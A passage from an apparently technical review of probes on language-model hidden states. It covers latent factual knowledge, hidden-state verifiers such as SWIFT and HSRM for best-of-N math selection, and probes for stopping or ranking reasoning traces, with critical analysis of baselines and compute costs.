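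The probe could also have learned to favour names written as they appear in Wikidata. Every correct answer in its training set matched the key, and the answers added by hand are copied from the key, while the wrong candidates are in the model's own words. Gekhman and colleagues trained classifiers on the text alone, and these scored between 49% and 51% on balanced test answers, compared with 64% for the probe, so an obvious wording cue is unlikely. But the text classifiers fitted their training data almost perfectly, so they may have missed a weak cue, and the test doesn't isolate the answers added by hand. Rewriting the wrong candidates in Wikidata's wording would be a more direct check.

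### What the probe gains, and what the missing answers would add

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to select one answer from the 1,000 samples. The accuracies, in percent, are:

| Generator | Greedy | Random sample | Majority vote | Highest P(a\|q) | Probe | Probe, missing correct answers added | Oracle (samples only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 16.4 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
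| Mistral-7B | 18.8 | 12.3 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.7 | 11.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 27.6 | 49.8 |
| Average | 21.2 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 44.3 |

The paper reports a 12% gain for the probe over greedy decoding, but this is a relative figure, equal to 2.5 percentage points. The gain over majority vote is 1.7 points, which is modest for 1,000 samples and consistent with the small gains Orgad and colleagues found on TriviaQA. The table omits P(True), the best external score on K, so it's unclear whether the probe would select answers better than the model's own rating of them.

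Adding the missing correct answers raises the probe's accuracy by another 8.3 points. This requires the answer key, so no real selector could do it. A better sampling method would also produce new wrong answers, and the probe might pick some of those, so 32% is an optimistic estimate of what better sampling alone could achieve.

The probe loses more accuracy by misranking the answers it has than from correct answers missing from the samples. It falls 20.6 points short of the oracle, so in about a fifth of the questions a correct sample was available and the probe chose a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues point out that some of those correct samples may be lucky guesses, which a model can easily make in 1,000 attempts. In those cases, the hidden states may contain nothing that would help a probe pick the correct answer.

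A large gap in K also doesn't predict a large gain. Gemma has the largest gap, 57%, but the probe improves its greedy accuracy by only one point. Llama's gap is 14%, and its accuracy improves by 3.3 points. K depends on all the pairs, including those between a second correct phrasing and an unlikely wrong answer, whereas selection depends only on which answer ranks first. The size of the gap also depends on how weak the external scores are.

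### Is it knowledge, and is it hidden?

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge for language models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) defines it by what a model outputs, while *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) proposes the philosopher Martin Davies's concept of tacit knowledge. An advantage of K is that anyone can compute it. It is also a stricter test than judging single statements, since a model can often detect that one answer is wrong without being able to identify the right one.

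The probe is unlikely to have learned the answers in training, because it was trained and tested on separate facts. A formula fitted to other people's marriages can't contain the name of a test subject's spouse, so whatever distinguishes the correct name must come from the model's hidden states. That information may be only an association between the name and the subject, which is often a good guide to the right answer, rather than a representation of truth.

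*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It divides wrong answers by whether they depend on a strong learned association with the subject, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. On Llama-3-8B, methods for detecting errors reached an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on such answers, versus 0.86 to 0.93 on wrong answers without such an association. The second kind made up most answers about obscure subjects. EntityQuestions has many obscure subjects, so a high K there may largely reflect the probe's ability to reject names unconnected to the subject. Perfect knowledge is harder to explain this way because the correct answer must also score higher than the wrong answers that depend on a strong association.

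*Inside-Out* also uses only one phrasing per question, so its experiment doesn't show whether an answer ranked first under one wording would stay first under another. This matters because *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) treats a probe's failure on unfamiliar forms of a statement as a sign that the underlying knowledge isn't robust.

Knowledge counts as hidden only if the probe beats every possible external score, and the experiment tests three. The true gap could be larger or smaller than 40%, because a better internal or external score might exist. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound, but that accounts only for a better internal score. P(True) used one prompt with no worked examples, while the probe was trained on 4,000 labelled answers. In a logic test, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, recovered most of a similar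 gap by using the margin between the model's YES and NO logits. P(True) already ranks answers by the equivalent margin between A and B, so that remedy can't close the gap here, though better prompts or a few labelled examples might.

Later work suggests that outputs can reveal more when the model gets a more helpful context. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it after reading the Wikipedia text that originally preceded it. The fact counts as known if the model can also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third without reasoning first. When models trained to reason did so, they recalled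 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states.

Reasoning also makes a correct answer more likely to appear among the samples. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, using the same four relations and a second set of factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified. With up to 100 samples per question, reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it at high k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its single-sample accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 45.7%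 without reasoning to 55.4%. Recalling related facts helped further. The model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal, for example, after listing the earlier ones.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve it. The 1,000-sample result is therefore best read as a limit on models that must answer immediately, as the prompt in *Inside-Out* required. Calderon and colleagues' paper and *Thinking to Recall* both share authors with *Inside-Out*, so they extend that work rather than independently replicate it. Neither paper trained a probe, which leaves open whether the answers that reasoning lets a model produce are the ones a probe would have ranked first.

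## Small probes against large reward models in mathematics

The answers in *Inside-Out* were a few words long, and picking among them with a probe gained less than two points over majority vote. A solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of tokens, and the usual way to pick one is with a reward model that processes the full text of every candidate. Such a model often has seven or eight billion parameters, at least as many as the generator. Hidden-state verifiers are meant to do the same job with a tiny fraction of the compute, since the generator has already produced the hidden states they use as input.

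LiLaVe, an early verifier of this kind from April 2025, extracts a correctness score from the generator's hidden states. The score can rank samples for best-of-N selection or supplement a majority vote. It can also control how much computation a question gets. In conditional majority voting, the generator draws more samples only if its first answer scores low. In conditional self-correction, the generator revises its answer if the score is low. Two later verifiers, SWIFT and HSRM, allow a closer comparison with reward models.

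### SWIFT: a score for every token

Orgad and colleagues had to locate the answer tokens before their probe could read them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this step by scoring every token and learning which ones matter. At token t, SWIFT joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector hₜ and computes two numbers:

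rₜ = w·hₜ + b

gₜ = σ(v·hₜ + a)

The first is the token's reward. The second is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much the token counts. The score of the whole solution is the weighted average

R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ

If a solution has three tokens with rewards of −1, 0.2 and 3 and gates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, its score is the gate-weighted average, 2.38, while a plain average would give 0.73. Without the gate, SWIFT's average accuracy on the MATH benchmark drops from 57.5% to 54.8%.

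Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and an embedding layer, each producing 4,096 numbers per token, so hₜ has 135,168 entries. SWIFT therefore has about 270,000 parameters for this model, 180,000 for Llama-3.2-3B and 300,000 for Ministral-8B, the other two generators in the experiment.

For each generator and dataset, Guo and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 6,000 questions at temperature 1 and labelled them by their final answers. They trained SWIFT on these solutions with the pointwise loss and tested it on 500 other questions. As baselines, they used six open reward models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, of which Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was the strongest on MATH. They also fine-tuned one of the six, EurusRM-7B, on SWIFT's training solutions.

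For Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies in percent are:

| Dataset | Selector | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | SWIFT | 47.2 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| MATH | Skywork | 47.2 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| MATH | EurusRM, fine-tuned | 47.2 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| GSM8K | SWIFT | 80.4 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | Skywork | 80.4 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 89.2 |
| GSM8K | EurusRM, fine-tuned | 80.4 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
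| AQuA-RAT | SWIFT | 53.6 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | Skywork | 53.6 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| AQuA-RAT | EurusRM, fine-tuned | 53.6 | 68.8 | 72.8 | 69.8 |

On average across the three generators and three values of N, SWIFT beats the best reward model by 4.6 points on MATH, 0.6 on GSM8K and 2.6 on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. With 500 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of one to two points, so the lead on GSM8K is too small to distinguish from noise. The lead on MATH is more reliable because SWIFT comes first for every generator at every N.

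Some of the reward models chose correct answers less often as the number of samples grew. Math-Shepherd-7B's accuracy in choosing among Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K solutions fell from 80.6% with four samples to 73.0% with 64, below the 80.4% for a single sample. Cobbe and colleagues saw a decline only beyond about 400 samples, with a verifier they had trained on their own generator's solutions. SWIFT's average accuracy on MATH rose from 54.3% with four samples to 59.7% with 64.

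Guo and colleagues also found that the tokens that contribute most to the score tend to be digits, mathematical symbols, the words "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the model's turn. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that the signal is strongest at the answer itself. In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. Llama-3.2-3B put 2 + 0.5x in the final box instead of 3. The largest negative contribution, −12.63, came from the x in that box.

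The text alone is enough to see that this answer contains an unknown. Some of SWIFT's gain may therefore come from rejecting solutions with a malformed or missing final answer. A good text verifier could reject these too, if it knew which format the question required.

### HSRM: a score from the ends of the reasoning steps

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reads far fewer hidden states but processes them with a larger network. It splits a solution into steps at each blank line and at each line break that follows a full stop. It takes the generator's final-layer hidden state at the token just before each break, so a solution with 15 steps yields 15 vectors. A linear layer reduces each vector to 256 numbers, and a two-layer Transformer combines information across the steps. HSRM then averages the results and converts the average into a score for the whole solution. ReProbe, a concurrent method, scores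 individual steps instead.

The probes range from 2.1 million parameters for the smallest generator to 3.4 million for the largest. Most of the difference comes from the size of the generator's hidden states.

For training, HSRM uses the pairwise loss described earlier, averaged over every pair of a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem:

L = (1 / (|P| × |M|)) Σ log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

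P is the set of correct solutions, M is the set of wrong ones, and the sum runs over every pair of a correct solution i and a wrong solution j. If two correct solutions score 3 and 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the two pairs contribute 0.05 and 0.31. Swapping the scores of the correct solutions would not change the loss, because no term compares them. Li and Zhu wanted this property because a strong generator often solves a problem in many of its samples, and the order among the correct ones doesn't matter.

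On GSM8K, the pairwise loss gave 85.9% accuracy and a within-question AUROC of 0.718, compared with 83.9% and 0.687 for a pointwise loss. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, it raised the AUROC from 0.587 to 0.620, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, well within the variation between training runs. Guo and colleagues found the pointwise loss slightly better for SWIFT, which averaged 57.5% on MATH with that loss and 57.0% with a pairwise one. Pairwise training seems to improve the ranking somewhat, but its effect on the accuracy of the selected answers is small and inconsistent.

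The main experiment used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, set to answer without a long reasoning trace. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems, AIME and OlympiadBench. Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and eight to each test problem. A rule-based program checked the final answers, and a language model with access to the answer key reviewed those the program couldn't confirm. This review changed about 3% of the labels, almost always from wrong to correct.

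The main text baseline, EORM, is a Transformer with about 55 million parameters that Li and Zhu trained with a pairwise loss. HSRM matched or beat it in 15 of the 16 combinations of generator and benchmark. Li and Zhu also ran both on three Llama models, with these best-of-8 accuracies in percent:

| Generator | EORM, GSM8K | HSRM, GSM8K | Oracle, GSM8K | EORM, MATH-500 | HSRM, MATH-500 | Oracle, MATH-500 |
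| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.3 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 26.5 | 30.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 81.1 | 93.0 | 43.4 | 47.9 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2 | 88.3 | 96.0 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 87.1 |

HSRM leads in all six comparisons, by 3 to 8 points, but still falls well short of the oracle, especially on MATH-500. For Llama-3.1-8B, 87.1% of the problems had a correct solution among the eight samples, and HSRM returned one for 56.8%. So in about three problems out of ten, a correct solution was available and HSRM chose a wrong one. Some of the correct solutions it missed may have reached the right answer by luck, but the gap to the oracle is far larger than HSRM's lead over EORM.

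The much stronger text baseline is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), its developers had a model complete the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step wrong if none of the completions reached the right answer. A 72-billion-parameter model then judged the steps too, and the developers kept only the solutions on which both methods agreed, about 1.5 million of the initial three million.

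HSRM nearly matches this reward model on GSM8K, but the reward model scores higher on the three harder benchmarks, most clearly on AIME. I would not rely heavily on the AIME result. HSRM had only 20 AIME problems for training and validation, and problems with no correct solution among the 64 samples contribute nothing to its loss. The test set has 70 problems, so each one is worth 1.4 points. HSRM might do better on AIME with more training data.

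### Were the text baselines strong enough?

Li and Zhu tested what the hidden states add by changing HSRM's input. These are the results on GSM8K with the 1.7-billion-parameter generator:

| Input | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Within-question AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 82.2 | 0.519 |
| Last step, final layer | 86.1 | 0.691 |
| All steps, final layer | 86.3 | 0.714 |
| Last step, top four layers | 86.3 | 0.715 |
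| All steps, top four layers | 86.9 | 0.724 |
| Text and hidden states | 86.2 | 0.707 |

The hidden states clearly help, and a single one provides most of the benefit. Adding the other steps and layers raises accuracy by less than a point, which is within the variation between training runs. The Transformer may not be essential either, since in another test a network with 0.4 million parameters that processes each step separately and averages the results was about as accurate as the default version.

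The text-only verifier, by contrast, ranks solutions little better than chance. But it was trained from scratch on solutions to at most 500 problems, while the hidden states came from a model pretrained on an enormous amount of text. The gap between 0.519 and 0.724 therefore shows how useful pretrained features are when training data is scarce. It doesn't show that the hidden states contain information about correctness that is missing from the text. Testing that would require a text verifier with comparable pretraining.

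EORM was at a similar disadvantage in this experiment. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, originally trained it on the full training sets of GSM8K and MATH, with 256 solutions per problem and five generators. Li and Zhu retrained it on 20 to 500 problems with 64 solutions each. This compares verifiers fairly on the same small amount of training data, but it is weak evidence of how well a text verifier can do with more.

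HSRM also improves with more data, though it can learn from little. When Li and Zhu increased the number of GSM8K training problems from 25 to 500, its accuracy rose from 83.4% to 86.2% and its within-question AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716. On MATH-500, increasing the number from 10 to 125 raised accuracy from 75.5% to 77.8% and AUROC from 0.528 to 0.596. An AUROC below 0.6 is weak, so hidden states give a small verifier only modest help on harder problems.

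SWIFT was compared with reward models that had plenty of pretraining, but some were poorly matched to the task. Starling-7B, for example, was trained on GPT-4's preferences between responses. When EurusRM-7B selected among Ministral-8B's answers on AQuA-RAT, accuracy fell from 48.4% with four samples to 27.2% with 64, although a single sample is right 56.6% of the time. A selector can do worse than chance if it gives higher scores to solutions that are marked wrong for ignoring the instruction to finish with one boxed letter. After fine-tuning, EurusRM reached 71.0% with 64 samples, compared with 78.0% for SWIFT. Most of the original 51-point gap therefore came from training on the task, which is also possible with a text model.

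The fine-tuned EurusRM is the fairest comparison for SWIFT, which beats it by 6.4 points on MATH. Fine-tuning raised EurusRM's average on MATH only from 51.0% to 51.1%. That could mean the text contains less evidence of correctness on harder problems, but the fine-tuning was also light. Guo and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on one randomly matched pair of right and wrong solutions per question, whereas SWIFT learned from all eight solutions.

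SWIFT's baselines also did not include Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), this model averaged 76.8% over four benchmarks when choosing among eight solutions from a 32-billion-parameter generator. Math-Shepherd-7B, one of SWIFT's baselines, averaged 70.0%. Beating Math-Shepherd is therefore weak evidence that SWIFT would beat current reward models.

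The comparison of HSRM with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has a different problem. Li and Zhu used the reward model's score for the last step as the score of the whole solution, whereas its developers multiply the scores of all the steps. In the developers' tests, the last-step score worked best for reward models with labels based only on completions, and worse for those with labels from a judge or from people. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's labels combine completions and a judge, so it's unclear how much using the last-step score lowers its accuracy, but the near-tie on GSM8K may slightly overstate HSRM's relative performance. Stronger text baselines are also appearing. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces one that uses less supervision than Qwen's process reward model and slightly beats it on MATH-500, averaged over six generators.

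Neither SWIFT's main comparisons nor HSRM's include majority vote, and reward models don't always beat it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares the two on eight samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct over seven benchmarks. Majority vote averages 66.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averages 67.6%. Math-Shepherd-7B and RLHFlow-8B-Deepseek, both among SWIFT's baselines, average 64.2% and 64.9%, so a probe could beat both and still do worse than majority vote.

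Li and Zhu do compare HSRM with several scores that need no training, including a solution's total log-probability, its length and the entropy of its token probabilities (a measure of the generator's uncertainty). The table gives HSRM's best-of-8 accuracy first, followed by that of the best simple score in each case:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
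| GSM8K | 85.6 / 83.2 | 92.6 / 92.2 | 95.0 / 94.3 | 95.8 / 95.4 |
| MATH-500 | 77.3 / 76.4 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 87.0 / 86.8 | 87.8 / 87.6 |
| AIME | 9.1 / 7.4 | 18.6 / 18.6 | 17.7 / 19.3 | 21.7 / 21.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.6 / 40.0 | 50.1 / 49.2 | 53.0 / 51.4 | 53.1 / 52.5 |

HSRM wins 12 of the 16 comparisons, but its average lead is only 0.6 points. Li and Zhu point out that the comparison favours the simple scores because it picks the best one for each cell after the fact. A user would have to choose in advance, and no single score is best everywhere: the shortest solution wins in some cells, for example, and the most probable one in others. HSRM's advantage is therefore partly its reliability. Even so, HSRM barely beats the best of a handful of simple scores, so the 55-million-parameter text model it also beats was not a very demanding baseline.

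HSRM's accuracy on MATH-500 with the 1.7-billion-parameter generator is 77.3% in this comparison but 66.9% in the test of loss functions. Li and Zhu mention an earlier data split for one of their other tables, and different splits may explain this gap too. Comparisons within a table are therefore safer than comparisons across tables.

### What the saving costs

The case for hidden-state verifiers is much stronger on compute. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters, roughly 3,500 times as many as HSRM. It also processes every token of a solution, while HSRM processes one vector per step. For a 500-token solution with 15 steps, the reward model processes 33 times as many positions. Multiplying the two factors shows that HSRM uses about 120,000 times less compute, in line with Li and Zhu's estimate of five orders of magnitude.

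That figure covers only verification, and the generator still has to write the solutions. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so reading a solution with the 7.6-billion-parameter reward model takes over four times as many operations as writing it with the 1.7-billion-parameter generator, but only about half as many as writing it with the 14-billion-parameter one. Replacing the reward model with HSRM would therefore cut total operations by about four-fifths with the smaller generator and a third with the larger. The proportion of time saved is probably smaller, because a reward model can read all the tokens of a finished solution at once, while the generator writes them one at a time.

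For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT reads 135,168 numbers per token. At two bytes each, the hidden states for a 500-token solution take up 135 megabytes. Those for the 48,000 training solutions for one dataset would take up about 6.5 terabytes, unless they were recomputed when needed. Selecting a response doesn't require storing the states, because the two sums in SWIFT's formula can be updated as the generator writes. Guo and colleagues also trained a version that reads only four layers, and its accuracy on the three mathematics sets averaged 74.5%, compared with 74.6% for all layers. HSRM needs far less space, since fifteen final-layer states from the same generator take up about 120 kilobytes.

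Both methods need access to the generator's internals, which companies that sell models through an API rarely provide. Guo and colleagues tried a version of SWIFT that reads only the logits, which some providers do expose. It averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as the best reward model (52.9%) but 4.7 points below full SWIFT. They tested it on open models, so the result doesn't show how well it would work with the limited logits a commercial provider exposes.

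A verifier trained on one generator's hidden states must be retrained for another, with new samples and labels. The two generators' hidden-state vectors may even differ in length, and Guo and colleagues say that SWIFT needs separate training for each model. A text reward model, by contrast, can score solutions from any generator. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, for example, uses the same Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for generators with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

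Training a small probe takes little compute but many labelled solutions. SWIFT used 48,000 for each generator and dataset, or 432,000 for the three generators and three mathematics sets. That is close to the 450,000 that Guo and colleagues list for Math-Shepherd, although Math-Shepherd's labels cover individual steps and so take more work to produce. A verifier that works on new datasets would need fewer labels, and HSRM did work on OlympiadBench in one test. The labels also require problems with known answers, which are plentiful in mathematics but not in many other fields.

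Guo and colleagues also combined SWIFT with a reward model. For each question, they scaled both verifiers' scores to run from 0 to 1 and picked the solution with the highest average. They also tried ranking the solutions with each verifier and picking the one whose worse rank was best. Combining the scores tended to improve accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but not on MATH, where SWIFT was already well ahead. Adding SWIFT to a reward model that is already running takes almost no extra computation.

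### Larger and newer generators

SWIFT's largest generators have 8 billion parameters and HSRM's largest has 14 billion. HSRM's test with Qwen3's long reasoning traces used only the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models. None of these experiments used a generator near the current frontier.

Existing results give some reason to expect smaller gains with larger generators. HSRM's average lead over the best simple score is 1.7 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter generator and only 0.2 to 0.3 points for the three larger ones. On the Llama models, its lead over EORM on GSM8K shrinks from 8.1 points at 1 billion parameters to 3.1 at 8 billion, though its lead on MATH-500 doesn't shrink. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026) tests a different hidden-state verifier and also reports especially large gains on smaller or less well-calibrated models.

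Easy benchmarks may account for part of this pattern. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already reaches about 95% on GSM8K with a simple score, which leaves little room for any verifier to improve. OlympiadBench leaves more room, yet HSRM beats the best simple score there by only 0.6 points at the same model size. However, HSRM had only 150 training problems from that benchmark, so the small lead could come from too little training data as much as from a limit of the hidden states.

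## Choosing among long reasoning traces

SWIFT and HSRM mostly ranked solutions that follow a single line of argument. A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, often for thousands of tokens, and may reach a result, recheck it and try another approach. The full text, called a reasoning trace, can therefore contain several tentative answers. A probe can be used to decide which tentative answer to stop at or to choose among finished traces.

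### Stopping at a tentative answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge the tentative answers in a reasoning trace. They split each trace into paragraphs at blank lines and started a new chunk at each paragraph containing a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to find the answer in each chunk and compare it with the correct answer. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. If a model working on 17 × 24 gets 398, writes "wait" and gets 408, then writes "double-check" and gets 408 again, the trace has three chunks, labelled wrong, right and right.

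The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each chunk. Zhang and colleagues allowed it up to 32 hidden units, but tuning produced a linear probe in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. They tested QwQ-32B and five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models fine-tuned to imitate R1's traces.

For the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, the AUROC is 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, it exceeds 0.9 on AIME, though that test has only 104 chunks from 25 problems. The scores are also fairly well calibrated, meaning about 80% of the answers the probe scores at 0.8 are right. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy ranges from 0.01 to 0.14, and is below 0.10 in 18 of the 24 combinations.

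Calibration matters here because the stopping rule uses the score, not just a ranking. The model stops at the first tentative answer whose score exceeds a threshold and returns that answer. On MATH, the distilled Llama model gets 88.6% right when it finishes every trace. A threshold of 0.9 gives the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and 0.85 gives 88.2% with 24% fewer. A threshold of 0.8 gives 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of chunks gives about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens.

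Saving tokens is easier than choosing the right answer. A probe that detected only how easy a question was would still beat a fixed cut-off by stopping early on easy questions, where the first answer is usually right, and letting the model continue on hard ones. The pooled AUROCs don't rule out that the probe detects only question difficulty.

The same doubt applies to a second finding, that the probe can predict whether the next answer will be right before the model has written it. The probe's accuracy is 69% halfway through a chunk and peaks at 79% at the end. But about 77% of the chunks in the training data are right, so always guessing "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its peak.

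Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared traces for the same problem. Their probe on a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model reaches an AUROC of 0.852 across 200 problems. But in the 14 problems with both right and wrong traces, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly, and the small difference between them was in the wrong direction. Fourteen problems are too few to settle whether the probe can rank traces for the same problem.

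### Comparing a trace with past successes and failures

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, did test selection among separate traces. They later published the method as *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. CLUE has no weights to optimise and uses two hidden states per layer, one at the marker that opens the deliberation and one at the marker that closes it. For layer l, it computes

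Δₗ = h(end)ₗ − h(start)ₗ

Averaging these differences over traces known to be correct gives Sₗ, and averaging them over traces known to be wrong gives Fₗ. The distance from a new trace to the correct average is

d(Δ, S) = (1/L) Σ ‖Δₗ − Sₗ‖

where L is the number of layers and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. The distance to the wrong average uses F in place of S. To classify a trace, CLUE picks the nearer average. To rank traces, it uses only the distance to the correct average, with the smallest first.

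A toy example has one layer with two dimensions. Two known correct traces have differences (3, 1) and (5, 1), so S = (4, 1). Two known wrong traces have (1, 2) and (1, 4), so F = (1, 3). Three new traces answer the same question, so they all start from the same state, here (1, 1).

| Trace | End state | Difference | Distance to S | Distance to F | Verdict | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
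| A | (4, 3) | (3, 2) | 1.41 | 2.24 | correct | 1 |
| B | (3, 4) | (2, 3) | 2.83 | 1.00 | wrong | 2 |
| C | (8, 2) | (7, 1) | 3.00 | 6.32 | correct | 3 |

Trace C is much closer to S than to F, but it ranks below B, which CLUE classifies as wrong. The ranking penalises any trace that moves unusually far, even if it moves in the direction typical of correct traces. With a single layer, the classification rule is equivalent to a linear probe with weights S − F, the difference-of-averages method from the first section. Ranking by that probe's score would put C first.

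Liang and colleagues call CLUE training-free, but it still needs labels. For each generator, they computed the averages from 10,000 correct and 10,000 wrong traces on older AIME problems and the harder MATH problems. They then sampled 64 traces per test question from three reasoning models: Nemotron-1.5B, Polaris-4B and DeepSeek-8B, a distilled model built on Qwen3. The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One baseline was DeepConf, which selects traces by the generator's confidence in its own tokens. The accuracies in percent are:

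| Generator | Test | Random | Majority vote | DeepConf | CLUE, top trace | CLUE, vote of top 16 | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
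| Polaris-4B | AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Polaris-4B | GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

A vote among the 16 traces CLUE ranks highest beats a majority vote among all traces in seven rows and ties in two. Its average lead is 6.6 points for Nemotron, 2.1 for Polaris and 2.7 for DeepSeek. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem accounts for 3.3 points and the largest lead, 13.3 points, is four problems. The consistency across rows is therefore more convincing than any single gain. CLUE does much better than DeepConf on Nemotron and about the same on DeepSeek, which fits the claim that hidden states help most where a model's confidence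 is unreliable.

Picking the single best-ranked trace is much less dependable. It beats majority vote in four rows, ties in two and loses in three. For Polaris on GPQA, it does worse than picking a random trace. CLUE's ranking therefore seems good enough to remove weak traces before a vote, but not to replace the vote.

Liang and colleagues also measured how often CLUE judges a single trace correctly, and compared it with GPT-4o as a judge. On Nemotron's AIME 2024 traces, CLUE is right 80.9% of the time, while GPT-4o is right 58.6% of the time when given only the final answer and 47.5% when given the whole trace. On Polaris's traces, CLUE is right 81.1% of the time, but 79.2% of those traces are correct, so a judge that approved every trace would do almost as well.

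On WebInstruct-verified, which covers subjects such as physics, law and finance, the paper reports only these verdicts and does not compare CLUE with majority vote or DeepConf. CLUE scores 60.4% on Nemotron's solutions and 59.2% on Polaris's, while GPT-4o as a judge scores 54.0% and 48.1%. Of Nemotron's 4,000 solutions, 2,737 appear to be wrong, so calling every one wrong would score 68%, higher than both CLUE and GPT-4o on that model.

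The paper attributes part of the variation between models to how they learned to reason. In a separate test on AIME 2024, CLUE helped Nemotron and Polaris, which were trained by reinforcement learning. It barely matched or fell below majority vote for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-4B, which learned by imitating worked solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning separates right from wrong reasoning more clearly because it penalises failures, whereas imitation shows a model only good examples.

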